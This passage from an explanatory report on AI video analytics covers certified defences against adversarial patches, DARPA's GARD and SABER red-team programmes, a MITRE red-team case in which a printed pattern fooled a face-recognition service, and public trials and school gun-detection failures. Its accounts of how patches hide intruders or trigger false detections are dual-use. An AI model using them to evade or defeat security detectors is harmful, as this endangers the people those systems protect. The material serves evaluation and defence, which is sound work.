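| YOLOR, VOC | 94.3 | 92.9 | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 93.9 | 92.6 | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 70.3 | 69.3 | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 69.6 | 68.9 | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

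ObjectSeeker lowers average precision on clean images by only about one point, much less than adversarial training does. However, an intruder would wear or carry the patch, and when the patch is on the object, ObjectSeeker guarantees detection for fewer than a quarter of objects, though it may still detect the others.

Any overlap counts as a detection in these percentages, so a box that touches only the man's boot would qualify. That is enough for an alarm that responds to any person in the picture, but may not be for a tripwire, which depends on where the box is.

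Patch size is another limitation. A square patch covering 1% of a square image is a tenth of the image's height, which is also CPNI's minimum height for an intruder on an operator's screen. A patch that large could completely hide a distant intruder from any detector. Testers can certify against smaller patches, but the results would not apply to a garment patterned from neck to ankle.

Certification also requires the object's true bounding box, which is known only for labelled test images. A site can measure what share of its test intrusions the guarantee covers, but it cannot tell whether the guarantee covers a live intrusion.

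Running a detector 121 times also takes a lot of computation. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, Xiang and colleagues reduced the time to 40 milliseconds per image. At that rate, a site with 200 cameras would need 1,600 processors to analyse 25 frames per second from each camera. They suggest using ObjectSeeker on recorded video or on only some of the frames. Defending against two patches requires pairs of masks, which takes even more computation. In a small test with two patches, each half the original size, the certified share for patches on the object was only 5.1%.

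Against one fixed attack on YOLOv3, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 69 for ObjectSeeker and 87 for NutNet. A site that expects attackers to copy existing patterns might reasonably prefer NutNet, but NutNet has no guarantee, so a site facing an opponent with time and expertise has more reason to value ObjectSeeker's partial proof of robustness.

Later work has reduced the computation needed for certification and extended certification to more images. *CertMask* (2025) calculates a set of masks that is certain to cover a patch of known size. The computation grows only linearly, but the paper leaves video and unknown patch sizes to future work. HiCert, which Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems Beyond Consistent Samples*, guarantees a warning instead of a correct answer. For a certified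 image, it detects every harmful patched version, and it can certify some images that the model misclassifies even without a patch. If false warnings are rare, a guaranteed warning could suit a control room, where an operator can look at the picture.

### GARD and the photographed patches

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) funded some of the research on masking, including SAC. *GARD*, DARPA's public description of the programme, says that existing defences were effective only against particular attacks and that the agency wanted defences that would work against broad categories of attack, as well as more realistic tests.

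Armory, GARD's test platform, runs defences against known attacks in set scenarios, which researchers can alter to see whether a result still holds (DARPA, 2021). It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. Google contributed a set of "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defence. Armory lets two laboratories run the same test and compare results, which researchers studying patches badly needed. A fixed collection of attacks can expose a weak defence, but somebody still has to design an attack against a particular defence to find out whether it is strong.

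*APRICOT*, GARD's dataset of photographed patches, addressed the shortage of physical tests (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019). The team printed 60 patches, each ten inches across, and 20 volunteers photographed them in public places with their phones. The resulting 1,011 images vary widely in distance, angle and lighting. The patches were meant to make a detector report an object that was not there, such as a person or a suitcase. At a guarded site, such a patch could cause false alarms, but it would not hide an intruder.

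The table shows how often the patches worked when pasted into photographs digitally and when photographed for real. It combines patches designed for the detector being tested with patches designed for the other two.

| Detector tested | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77% | 38% | 24% | 11% |
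| SSD | 65% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| RetinaNet | 76% | 31% | 27% | 4% |

The photographed patches typically filled about 2% of the image, compared with 5% to 25% for the digital ones, so printing and photography were not the only causes of the drop. Among patches designed for Faster R-CNN that filled less than a tenth of the image, the detector reported the intended object in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs, so size may explain much of the drop for that detector. The rates for "any false object" are also hard to interpret, because the detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. An ordinary colourful poster might have had a similar effect.

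Braunegg and colleagues then trained a network to find the patches. Its average precision was 0.943 after training on pasted adversarial patches and 0.936 after training on squares and other shapes filled with random noise. The network had evidently learned to find bright, busy shapes, whether or not they could fool a detector. Most of the mistakes it made with high confidence involved colourful, heavily textured objects. In a shopping centre, it might flag patterned shirts and miss a patch that looked like plain cloth.

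Liu and colleagues also tested SAC on real photographs from APRICOT. With SAC, detectors reported the attacker's intended object in 3 of the 138 test photographs (2.17%), down from 11 (7.97%). This is encouraging, but the counts are too small to measure the defence precisely.

In March 2024, a DARPA official told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The programme was due to wind down that fiscal year. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive attack on SAC came the following year.

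### A shared way to describe attacks

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning gives red teams common terms for describing their tests, so that other teams can tell exactly what they tried. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur (training or use), the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control. The goals include making a system unusable, causing wrong outputs, and extracting private information. For a camera system, these might mean flooding the control room with false alerts, hiding one intruder, or recovering faces from the training data. Testers can also use the categories to record which kinds of attack they left out. The taxonomy also covers defences and their limitations, including the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

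MITRE ATLAS focuses more on how an attack unfolds. MITRE, the American non-profit whose researchers made APRICOT, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, such as gathering information or gaining access to a model, and links them to case studies and possible countermeasures.

In one of these cases, MITRE's red team tested a commercial face identification service. The team researched the service, gained access through a valid account, and queried it to learn which identities it could recognise. They built a substitute model from public data and computed a pattern to fool it. When they printed the pattern and placed it in front of a camera, the commercial service identified the wrong person.

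Several steps came before the printed pattern, so limiting accounts, restricting queries or watching for unusual queries might have stopped the attack without any change to the model. But one successful demonstration does not establish a detection rate, and a face service that accepts queries is more exposed than a fence camera whose results stay in the control room. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy help a security team decide what to test, but the team still has to measure how often each attack works at its own site.

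### SABER and tests in the field

A newer DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team that can measure the risk these attacks pose to deployed military systems. DARPA says nobody has practically demonstrated the attacks in operational settings. Researchers have usually tested them in simulation or in well-controlled physical environments, so the risk remains largely unknown.

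According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), the programme lasts 24 months and consists of repeated exercises rather than a single inspection. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian describes its four stages in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of planning, the teams spend nine months on exercises with unmanned ground vehicles, looking for weaknesses and improving their methods between exercises. They do the same with drones, then write up their tactics and procedures.

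Bastian argues that earlier work focused too much on the model, when an attacker could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that delivers data to the model. Majumdar and colleagues similarly argue for testing whole systems. They add that an organisation has to track each finding, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems, and they warn that red teaming without these steps is merely for show.

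The red team for DARPA's SABER programme combines several contractors (DARPA's answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2025). In February 2026, BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026), and Lockheed Martin received one worth up to $4.7 million (HigherGov contract database). In May, Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop software and take part in field tests (Kitware, 2026).

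If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the ground-vehicle exercises would run from about mid-2026 into 2027. The public information so far consists of plans and contracts, and includes no detection rates or attack success rates. Any results will come from vehicles moving through changing surroundings. An attacker has less time to prepare for a passing vehicle than for a fixed camera, which he can study for weeks.

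## Public trials in London and France, 2022 to 2026

Transport for London and the French state have both tried video analytics on working cameras and reported the results, whereas DARPA has yet to publish results from the field. The two trials are useful because they recorded ordinary failures and counted how many correct alerts required staff to act, but neither tested the software against people trying to defeat it.

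### Acting out incidents at Willesden Green

From October 2022 to the end of September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) ran software from Virgin Media O2 on the existing cameras at Willesden Green, an Underground station with many passengers and few staff. The cameras were analogue and about 20 years old, and the team did not move them, according to TfL's end-of-trial review, *Smart Stations*. TfL chose 11 of 77 possible uses, including detecting people on the track, weapons, unattended bags, wheelchairs and fare evasion. Station supervisors received alerts on a computer or tablet and could mark each as valid, valid but needing no action, or invalid.

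Before switching on each trigger, the team acted out the behaviour at the station, often over many days. The simulations provided training footage and showed whether an alert reached the dashboard. The team had to test some triggers while the station was closed, including those for weapons and for people on the track. In the weapons test, a police firearms officer carried a handgun and a machete to different parts of the station.

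TfL was pleased with the weapon tests, given the poor image quality, but did not report how many attempts the officer made or how often the software detected him. The weapons trigger raised six alerts. TfL knew of no real weapons incident during the trial, and its counts include simulations, so all six may have come from tests. Training and testing also used the same cameras and acted behaviour, so the results may not carry over to a real attacker in a crowd.

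The team could not get the training data it needed to detect aggression, so it used raised arms as a substitute. Staff could also raise their arms to call for help if they could not reach their radios. Raised arms triggered 66 alerts, but no violence against staff was reported during the trial, so there was no real case to test the system on.

### Correct alerts that nobody needed

The system raised more than 44,000 alerts. Over 26,000 concerned fare evasion, and these did not go to station staff, because TfL and the unions feared violent confrontations. Supervisors received the other 19,000 or so, an average of 55 a day.

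Many fare-evasion alerts correctly showed two people passing through a gate together, but the pair was often a parent and child, and the alerts rose sharply at school travel times. The team corrected this by excluding anyone shorter than the gate. The software might therefore miss an adult who stooped behind another passenger, although crawling under a gate triggered a separate alert.

Other triggers had similar problems. More than 7,000 alerts were for people in areas closed to passengers, but at one platform gate the system kept detecting train drivers, who had to walk through whenever a train terminated there. TfL stopped monitoring that gate. The litter detector accurately found newspapers and paper cups, but this annoyed staff so much that the team switched it off. The team also switched off the detectors for unfolded bicycles and electric scooters, after 644 alerts, because the software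 could not distinguish electric scooters from children's scooters.

Staff acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts sent to them, but only 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which covered passengers standing past the yellow line or sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes. TfL had set some of the time limits for these alerts using behaviour seen before past suicide attempts, so a quick response mattered. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days later, which raised the average response time. The team then made the system acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour, which would lower the recorded average even if nobody responded sooner.

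A later trial at Custom House, on the Docklands Light Railway, covers a much narrower task. According to *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*, the software looks for people and objects on the rails and ignores the trains.

### Outages that look like a quiet day

When analytics software stops working, it raises no alerts, just as when there is nothing to report. At Willesden Green, a fire panel test cut the power, and a network switch went back to its original settings. The backup power supply that should have prevented this had not been installed as planned. On another occasion, one of the two graphics processors failed but the dashboard stayed online, and it took the team a few days to notice that some expected alerts were missing. The system was also offline for several days because its router's SIM card had used up its data allowance.

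The dashboard failed daily for several weeks in the month before the trial went live. The device that converted the camera signals was sending pictures in bursts, about 4 million in ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000. This overloaded the computer running the detectors until it stopped processing frames. The computer then recovered by itself, so anyone who checked between failures would have found it working.

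The detection rate should count intrusions missed during these outages. If a system detects 90% of intrusions while running but is down 5% of the time, it detects 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of them overall. After the outages, TfL introduced separate reports on whether each camera was online and how many frames per second the software was processing. The second report is needed because a camera can be online while the processor analysing its pictures is not working.

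### The French results by task

In May 2023, France passed a law allowing a trial of real-time video analytics at sports, recreational and cultural events, in preparation for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) approved these provisions, subject to reservations about how the authorities must interpret them. The software could look for eight kinds of event, including intrusions, abandoned objects, crowd surges and fires. It could not use facial recognition, and a person had to check each alert.

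The law also required an independent evaluation, which the Comité d'évaluation published in 2025 as *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées*. The committee consisted of members of parliament, academics and lawyers, together with representatives of the police and transport companies that used the software. Both groups approved the findings on technical performance.

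The next table covers the Olympic period for RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and the national railway SNCF. Both used software from the French company Wintics. Precision is the share of alerts that were technically correct, while the useful share counts only the correct alerts that the operator considered relevant to its work.

| Operator and task | True alerts | False alerts | Useful alerts | Precision | Useful share |
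|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, intrusion | 1,222 | 324 | 11 | 79% | 0.7% |
| RATP, crowd density | 305 | 41 | 1 | 88% | 0.3% |
| RATP, abandoned objects | 42 | 151 | 2 | 22% | 1.0% |
| SNCF, abandoned objects | 102 | 168 | 21 | 38% | 7.8% |

RATP's three tasks together produced 2,085 alerts, of which 75% were correct but only 14, or 1 in 149, were useful. That is almost the same as the 1 in 148 at the invented site with 200 cameras, where nearly all the alerts were false. RATP's correct alerts were mostly not useful because the "intruders" were authorised staff or security teams were already dealing with the situation.

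The two operators' shares of useful alerts are not directly comparable because RATP counted alerts that its monitoring staff passed on to the security control room, while SNCF counted objects it considered worth checking, such as luggage or gas cylinders. Of SNCF's 102 correct detections, 81 were buckets, brooms and other cleaning equipment.

One incident could also produce many alerts. RATP set a minimum of 30 seconds between alerts of the same type from the same camera and area. A maintenance worker who spent ten minutes on the track could generate about 20 correct alerts, so the 1,222 correct intrusion alerts probably involved far fewer people.

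SNCF also reported that more than 80% of its 989 Olympic alerts were correct, but that figure does not fit its others. It counted 102 correct object alerts and 5 correct density alerts during the Games, and 660 correct intrusion alerts across all six events in its trial. Even if all 660 had occurred during the Games, only 767 of the 989 alerts would be correct, or 78%.

The Paris police compiled no statistics during the Olympics. During the Paralympics they recorded 401 alerts for crowd density, of which 42 were false. They also recorded 21 alerts for people or vehicles going the wrong way, none of them false. Three of the seven fire alerts were false. The detector for fallen people never reached operational use because, in early tests, it confused them with any object of a similar size.

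### 37,194 alarms at Cannes

Cannes, the only town to take part, tested software from another company, Videtics, during its film festival in May 2024. Seventeen cameras raised 37,194 alarms in 13 days, about 170 per camera per day. An alarm arrived every 30 seconds on average, more than the single police officer on duty could manage. Officers assessed 25,639 of the alarms, and none required anyone to go to the scene. Nobody assessed the other 11,555, so it is unknown whether any of those were important.

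Only the detectors for people entering an area and for direction of travel worked. The people detected entering restricted areas were the festival's security guards. The gun detector raised many false alarms, including for people stretching out an arm or scratching their nose, and missed some police officers' guns, especially those held close to the body. The fire detector responded to headlights, illuminated signs, and fountains at sunrise and sunset. The software also classified a pavement as a person lying on the ground.

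### Perspective, puddles and people sitting down

The committee traced many of the false intrusion alerts to perspective. An installer draws the detection area on a flat picture, so someone standing safely on a platform can overlap the part of the picture that shows the track. The size of this effect depends on the height of the camera. If a person of height p stands at distance d from a camera at height h, his head hides the ground at a distance of

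D = dh / (h − p)

RATP's platform cameras are at most about 2.6 metres up. A person 1.7 metres tall, standing 3 metres from such a camera, hides the ground behind them up to 8.7 metres from the camera. With a camera 6 metres up, that distance is only 4.2 metres. People therefore block more of the ground from a low camera, yet the committee found that low cameras gave excellent results for intrusion detection in good light, presumably because people appear larger and the installer can adjust the detection area to the view. In a related problem at SNCF, the software at first reported passengers getting on and off trains as being on the track.

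The operators had adjusted their systems in fine weather, and heavy rain at the start of the Olympics made some detectors so unreliable that staff temporarily switched off certain cameras. The software also worked much worse at night, even with infrared. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing site east of Paris, many false intrusion alerts came from moving branches, animals and insects, which were already familiar causes of false alarms in the 1980s.

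Abandoned objects were even harder to detect, because the software has to determine what counts as an object and whether its owner has left. Station furniture caused 94 of SNCF's 168 false alerts, and puddles, reflections or light caused another 35. At the Gare du Nord, the team had adjusted the system before furniture was added for the Games and before rain left puddles. More seriously, the software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects.

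The software could also fail to detect an owner who was sitting down, hidden behind their luggage, or dressed in a colour similar to the floor. It made the opposite error when a stranger stopped beside a bag whose owner had left, treating the stranger as the owner. It therefore worked best when the area around the bag was empty, which is unusual in a busy station. Matching people by the colour of their clothes might help, but the trial did not allow it. The committee raised the possibility of allowing it while keeping the ban on biometric identification.

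Operators had to work out what had caused each alert, because neither product marked the object or person on the live picture. RATP would have liked it to be marked, but SNCF preferred its staff to examine the whole picture without being influenced by the software.

### What adjustment improved

SNCF's results improved after the preparation phase. Over 23 days before the Games, 225 of its 662 alerts were correct, a precision of 34%. Across the six events that followed, precision was 57% for intrusions and objects combined (74% for intrusions and 33% for objects).

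Cannes also had a better experience at later events, including a marathon and a Christmas market. The town chose lower cameras, raised the alert thresholds and prepared more closely with Videtics. Officers reported fewer false alerts and said the remaining ones made more sense. This time the software detected soldiers' rifles, along with toy pistols and a blunt katana won at a fairground stall. The katana alert was the only one at any of the Cannes events that led to a check on the ground. At the marathon, the direction detector worked in reverse, and Videtics could not fix it before the race ended.

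The software did not learn during the trial, so the committee attributed the gains to better settings, more practised staff and closer work with the suppliers. This suggests a short demonstration can understate a product's performance. But a site can lose these gains quickly if somebody knocks a camera or puts up new barriers. Cannes had fewer false alerts after raising its thresholds, but did not measure whether it also missed more real events.

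### The events nobody counted

Missed events can be counted only if someone knows what happened in front of the cameras. In France, the committee had repeatedly asked operators to have staff watch at least a sample of the footage and compare what they saw with the alerts, but only some operators did this, and only occasionally.

SNCF compared the software's alerts with incidents reported to its control room and found no missed events of the kinds it was looking for. This was a weak check, because an incident that neither the software nor the staff noticed would not be in the reports. When crowding caused problems at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF found that none of the cameras set up to detect crowding could have seen it.

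The Paris police made no checks of this kind until the committee asked for one. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software had detected two police patrols entering the monitored area, and the police then confirmed that no other patrol had been there that day. Two detections out of two support a detection rate of only 22%, by the same formula that gives 90% for 29 out of 29.

The committee also wanted staff to leave bags, simulate the start of a fire and walk into restricted areas to see whether the software would react. The operators did not run these tests, saying they lacked the time and resources. The committee accepted this explanation for crowd surges, which are hard to stage, but was less convinced for other tasks. Even 29 staged intrusions at one site, all detected in varied conditions, would have supported a stronger claim about detection than RATP's 1,222 correct alerts, which do not show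 how many people the software missed.

The same gap makes the high precision for crowding and crowd surges hard to interpret, because a setting that almost never triggers an alert will produce few false ones, however many events it misses. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd surge so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. Several operators reported crowding only when there were more than five people per square metre.

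The London trial included staged tests, unlike the French one, but TfL reported no detection rate from them, so neither trial gave buyers one. For fare evasion, TfL's team watched hours of recordings to find incidents that the software had missed, then used them to improve the models. Alerts increased hugely, which suggests that the earlier versions had missed many incidents.

### What the software added for its users

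French operators rarely intervened because of an alert. SNCF intervened seven times in 56 days, six for intrusions and one for an abandoned object. In one case, the software detected someone on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was willing to crawl under a locomotive. An accident there could have disrupted trains to London for hours, so one such detection might justify many unnecessary alerts.

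RATP claimed 62 interventions, but the committee said these were cases that staff had passed to the control room, and that only a few led to an intervention. The Paris police recorded 55 alerts during the Paralympics that prompted some action by the control room, while the committee attributed one intervention to the software.

Heavy policing during the Games explains part of this. At one stadium, a camera monitored a side entrance that police were already guarding. The software was more useful on a large uninhabited island at Vaires-sur-Marne, which had no permanent patrol but which officers could reach quickly by bicycle. SNCF argues that it would have intervened much more often in normal times. This is plausible, but an understaffed station also has fewer people to respond, and SNCF did not use the software where nobody could arrive in time.

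Most staff who used the software wanted to keep it. RATP's staff were enthusiastic, and five of SNCF's six video operators favoured further trials. One said that the false alerts did not bother him because he could always see what had caused them. A police officer was more cautious: "Perhaps it's the future, not the present." At Cannes, officers were discouraged after the festival but more positive after the later events. These opinions show that staff found the alerts manageable, but staff cannot judge how many events a system misses unless someone tells them.

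### Critics and the law in late 2026

The committee found no breach of the law or of fundamental rights, but warned that people could become used to such surveillance. It took no position on whether the trial should continue. Critics object to both the surveillance and its weak results. In a Senate debate in May 2026, Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie argued that the software did not work for crowd surges or weapons and was uneven for abandoned objects, as reported in Public Sénat's *Loi « RIPOST »*. Laurent Nuñez, the interior minister, called the software an indispensable aid for people watching many screens. Opponents in the lower house had complained that private companies write the algorithms without real public control, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025*.

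The trial was due to end in March 2025. Parliament tried to extend it through a law on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had no link to the transport bill as first introduced, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council. Parliament then extended the trial to the end of 2027, and in August 2026 the RIPOST law, a wider law on crime and public order, extended it again to the end of 2030.

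The new law also covers buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Authorisations for these places last up to three months and can be renewed. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) argues that this could make the surveillance almost permanent, and describes the repeated extensions as a strategy of small steps. The group also asks whether the evaluation committee will be reappointed.

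The interior minister still has to name the buildings, and lawyers were waiting for the list in early October, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026). The trial still excludes political demonstrations. In January 2026, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled against the city of Nice, finding that no law authorised it to systematically analyse its camera footage with algorithms.

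## AI gun detection in schools, 2023 to 2026

At Cannes, false alerts from the gun detector mostly wasted officers' time. Schools in the United States have connected similar software to thousands of cameras, where an alert can lock down a building or bring armed police. The process failed at a different point in each of three incidents in 2025. At Antioch High School in Nashville, a student opened fire with a gun. The supplier said the gun was not visible to any camera running the software. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, police drew their guns on a student with a crisp packet after staff had cancelled the alert. At a middle school in Florida, human reviewers approved an alert triggered by a clarinet.

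### How the software looks for a gun

Omnilert and ZeroEyes, two of the main American suppliers, both analyse video from a school's existing cameras. A detector looks for people and the objects around them. Omnilert's monitoring staff review any possible gun that scores above a set threshold (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). If they approve one, school security staff receive video and an enlarged image of the suspected weapon, and decide whether to call the police. Customers can do the first review themselves, but Baltimore County outsourced it to Omnilert, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). When it announced the sale, Omnilert promised that its product could verify a gun and then, within seconds, start locking doors, notifying police and sending alerts.

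A gun is a small target. Suppose a camera records frames 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 90 degrees. At distance d its view is 2d wide, so an object of length s, seen side-on, covers

1,920 × s / 2d = 960 s/d pixels

| Distance | Phone, 15 cm long | Pistol, 19 cm long | Same pistol if the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 29 pixels | 36 pixels | 12 pixels |
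| 10 metres | 14 pixels | 18 pixels | 6 pixels |
| 20 metres | 7 pixels | 9 pixels | 3 pixels |

Fingers cover the grip, and a pistol turned 60 degrees from side-on looks half as long. At ten metres, it may appear as only a dark bar a few pixels long sticking out of a fist. A phone or a folded packet can look the same, so the position of the hand and arm is an important clue. Analysing the frame in sections avoids shrinking it, but takes more computing power.

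A higher threshold would exclude many of these lookalikes but also miss some real guns. Omnilert says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome.

A video detector cannot find a concealed gun at any threshold, because a pistol in a bag does not appear in the picture. Walk-through scanners can find hidden weapons but raise far more alerts. Baltimore's city schools, a separate district from Baltimore County, have Evolv scanners in 27 high schools. About 30% of the 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. That is about 4,200 alerts a day, nearly all for items such as laptops and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in one school year and one BB gun in the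 next.

### Antioch: a gun the cameras did not see

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots in 17 seconds in the Antioch cafeteria, killing a 16-year-old girl and then himself. Omnilert's system was active but raised no alert. The company told Undark that nobody had brandished the weapon in view of "cameras running visual gun detection" (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*). Omnilert has since recommended that schools enable detection on all eligible cameras, which suggests some cameras at Antioch were recording without it.

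Omnilert's chief executive said the software had not failed to recognise the gun, because the gun was not visible. The school district's spokesman said instead that the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read", according to the legal complaint described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. It is unclear from the public statements which account is right, and the remedy depends on the answer. The school needs to enable or move cameras if no enabled camera had a view of the gun, and it also needs more pixels on each person if a camera did have a view but the gun was too far away.

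A detection might also have come too late. Undark reports that the whole process, from capturing an image to sending officers, takes under five seconds. If the student drew the gun only as he began to fire, an alert after five seconds would have left 12 seconds of shooting, too little time for an officer to travel to the school. The software can prevent the first shot only if an attacker holds the gun in view of a camera for some time before firing.

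Antonyous Henin, a student grazed in the arm by a bullet, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, in May 2026. Henin's lawyers allege that Omnilert knew, or should have known, that camera placement, distance, angle and lighting could cause it to miss a gun (quoted in NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*). They say the company had advertised "unparalleled reliability", then removed the phrase after the shooting and added a warning about false alerts. They accuse the installer of negligently installing, configuring, testing and maintaining the system. A proper test at installation could have revealed any gap in the cafeteria's coverage.

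### Kenwood: armed police after a cancelled alert

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos while he and three friends waited for a ride home from football practice. The table combines the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the findings Maryland's education inspector general published in November 2025, and the allegations in the students' November 2026 lawsuit, as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

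| Time (p.m.) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 | The detector flags an object in Allen's hand | Accepted by all sides |
| | It gives the object a confidence score of 90% | Allegation |
| | Omnilert's reviewers approve the image | Confirmed by Omnilert |
| 7:04 | Five school employees and ten police employees receive the alert | District (time), inspector general (recipients) |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer review the alert and cancel it | District |
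| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct | District |
| | She sends him a screenshot of Allen | Allegation |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers | Allegation |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | District |

The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the packet itself. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, quotes the finding that the item "extended slightly beyond the fingers" near hip or pocket level. According to The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert's spokesman had blamed the lighting and the packet's colouring as well as Allen's grip. Both explanations fit a detector that works from only a few pixels.

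The inspector general found no racial bias, noting that the software analyses a moving object, not a person's race. Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather does not accept the finding. A stronger check would compare false alert rates for people with different skin tones holding the same objects, because a detector that does not use race as an input can still perform differently on darker hands in poor light.

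Recipients got the cancellation as a text message, and the inspector general found that they could overlook it when enlarging the picture on a phone. The principal overlooked it until she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff, and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds. She had received no training on Omnilert, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*. The district said it had trained administrators before switching the system on, but could not give the inspector general any attendance records.

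The principal's message to the school's police officer cautioned that the object "might not" be a weapon. By 7:23, the first officer was responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which omitted that caution. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. Ten police employees had received the alert, and cancellations go to the same recipients, but the police still responded.

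The students allege that at least six police cars came. They say that officers, many with guns drawn, made all four of them kneel, then handcuffed and searched them, and that the officers had the picture of Allen but did not examine it first. Their lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that she had not seen it. No court has ruled on these claims.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law represents the students. In *Omnilert*, it says they want damages and a ban on Gun Detect and comparable systems in the county's schools until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The district could meet those conditions without making the detector more accurate. Omnilert has apologised to the students and says "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

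On 7 November 2025, two days after a staff safety meeting, officers searched Parkville High, another school in the county, and found no weapon. The AI Incident Database also attributes that search to an Omnilert alert.

### Florida: a clarinet that passed human review

In December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown. The company says its analysts confirm each detection before anyone notifies the school or the police, so at least one analyst presumably also judged the clarinet to be a gun. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* (Jacobs) quotes the principal asking parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. The student may therefore have been holding the clarinet like a rifle, which would have misled both the detector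 and the analyst.

A reviewer who sees only the image that fooled the detector is a weak safeguard because he tends to make the same mistake. At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers approved a still image. School officials, who also received a short video and the camera's location, cancelled the alert within two minutes. One case can't prove that the video made the difference, but it is a good reason to test reviewers with both still images and video.

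Careful review also takes time, and two minutes is far longer than the shooting at Antioch lasted. That delay matters less for the police response, since officers took six minutes to reach Kenwood after the principal's report. A school could lock its doors on an unconfirmed alert and call the police only after a second review, but it would have more lockdowns like the one in Florida.

### What is known about accuracy

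Baltimore County provides the best public figures on false alerts. Staff there have received thousands of alerts since 2023 and had to notify the police about fewer than 1% of them, according to The Banner's account of the inspector general's report. The students' lawyers describe the other 99% as false positives. That may slightly overstate the error rate, because a correct alert can also need no response, for example when the camera detects a police officer's pistol. Assuming that Omnilert's reviewers had approved all the alerts, most were not worth acting on even after human review.

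One of the lawyers, Lon Engel, says there are 12 false positives a day. At that rate, each of the 9,500 cameras counted by the inspector general would raise a false alert about once every 790 days. Few outdoor intrusion detectors have a false alert rate that low, but the district would still get more than 4,000 false alerts a year.

Twelve alerts a day across 165 schools is about one per school every two weeks, so a principal gets little practice with them, and each may look serious. Suppose each recipient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on a cancelled alert. At 12 alerts a day, somebody would do so about once every eight weeks with 15 recipients, or once every 24 weeks with five. This supports the inspector general's recommendation that the district review how many people receive alerts.

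Given these figures, if other alerts had confidence scores similar to the alleged 90%, such a score clearly did not mean a 90% chance of a dangerous weapon. Guns are common in a detector's training images but very rare in schools, so its scores can be far too high there.

No comparable figures exist for missed guns. ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but that total includes fake ones. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), a trade magazine article, reports that a system in one district identified six real firearms. Those detections matter, since an attacker could have been carrying any of the six. But as in the French trial, neither count gives a detection rate, and a school seldom learns of a missed gun unless somebody fires it.

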